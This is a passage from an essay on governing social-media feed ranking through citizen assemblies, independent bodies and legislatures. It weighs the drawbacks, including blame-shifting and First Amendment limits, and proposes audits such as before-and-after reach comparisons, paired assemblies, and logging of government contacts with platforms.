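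Under this arrangement, a government that wanted to bury criticism would have to persuade or bypass several groups. A company could still use its speed and technical knowledge. Countries could hold their own assemblies and reach different answers, which would leave more room for disagreement than a single worldwide policy.

Dividing authority over the goals also has drawbacks. If the feed goes wrong, the company can blame the assembly, the assembly can blame its briefing and the legislature can blame both. People will compete for the power to appoint the independent body, so appointments should come from several sources and members should serve long, non-renewable terms. In the United States, a law that made companies follow an assembly's weights would probably run into First Amendment problems. A company could voluntarily promise to follow them, but could break that promise when the results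 became inconvenient.

### How to tell whether it resists capture

An arrangement that has run without conflict under a friendly government has not been tested. The best test would be a change of government or owner. Auditors could publish their method in advance, follow the same political accounts for a year before and after the change, and see whether either side's reach shifted. With 67 accounts, Ibrahim and Girmay could detect only moderate or large effects. Auditors would need about 390 accounts on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations with a simple comparison.

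Decisions that hurt powerful people would be further evidence. An independent body should sometimes publish results that embarrass the government that appointed it, and a company should sometimes carry out an assembly's decision that lowers its income. If neither happens in several years of contested cases, observers should suspect that the participants have learned to avoid questions that could lead to such outcomes.

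One way to check whether organisers steer an assembly would be to have two organisers with different funders put the same question to separate, randomly drawn groups. With 100 people in each group, the two votes would usually differ by no more than about 14 percentage points by chance. A gap of 30 points would suggest that the briefing or the moderators had influenced the result.

None of this would catch an official who calls a platform and asks it to rank a story lower. To catch this, companies and governments would both have to log every contact about ranking, including informal ones, and let an outside body inspect the logs. Investigators could start with any mismatches between the two sides' logs.
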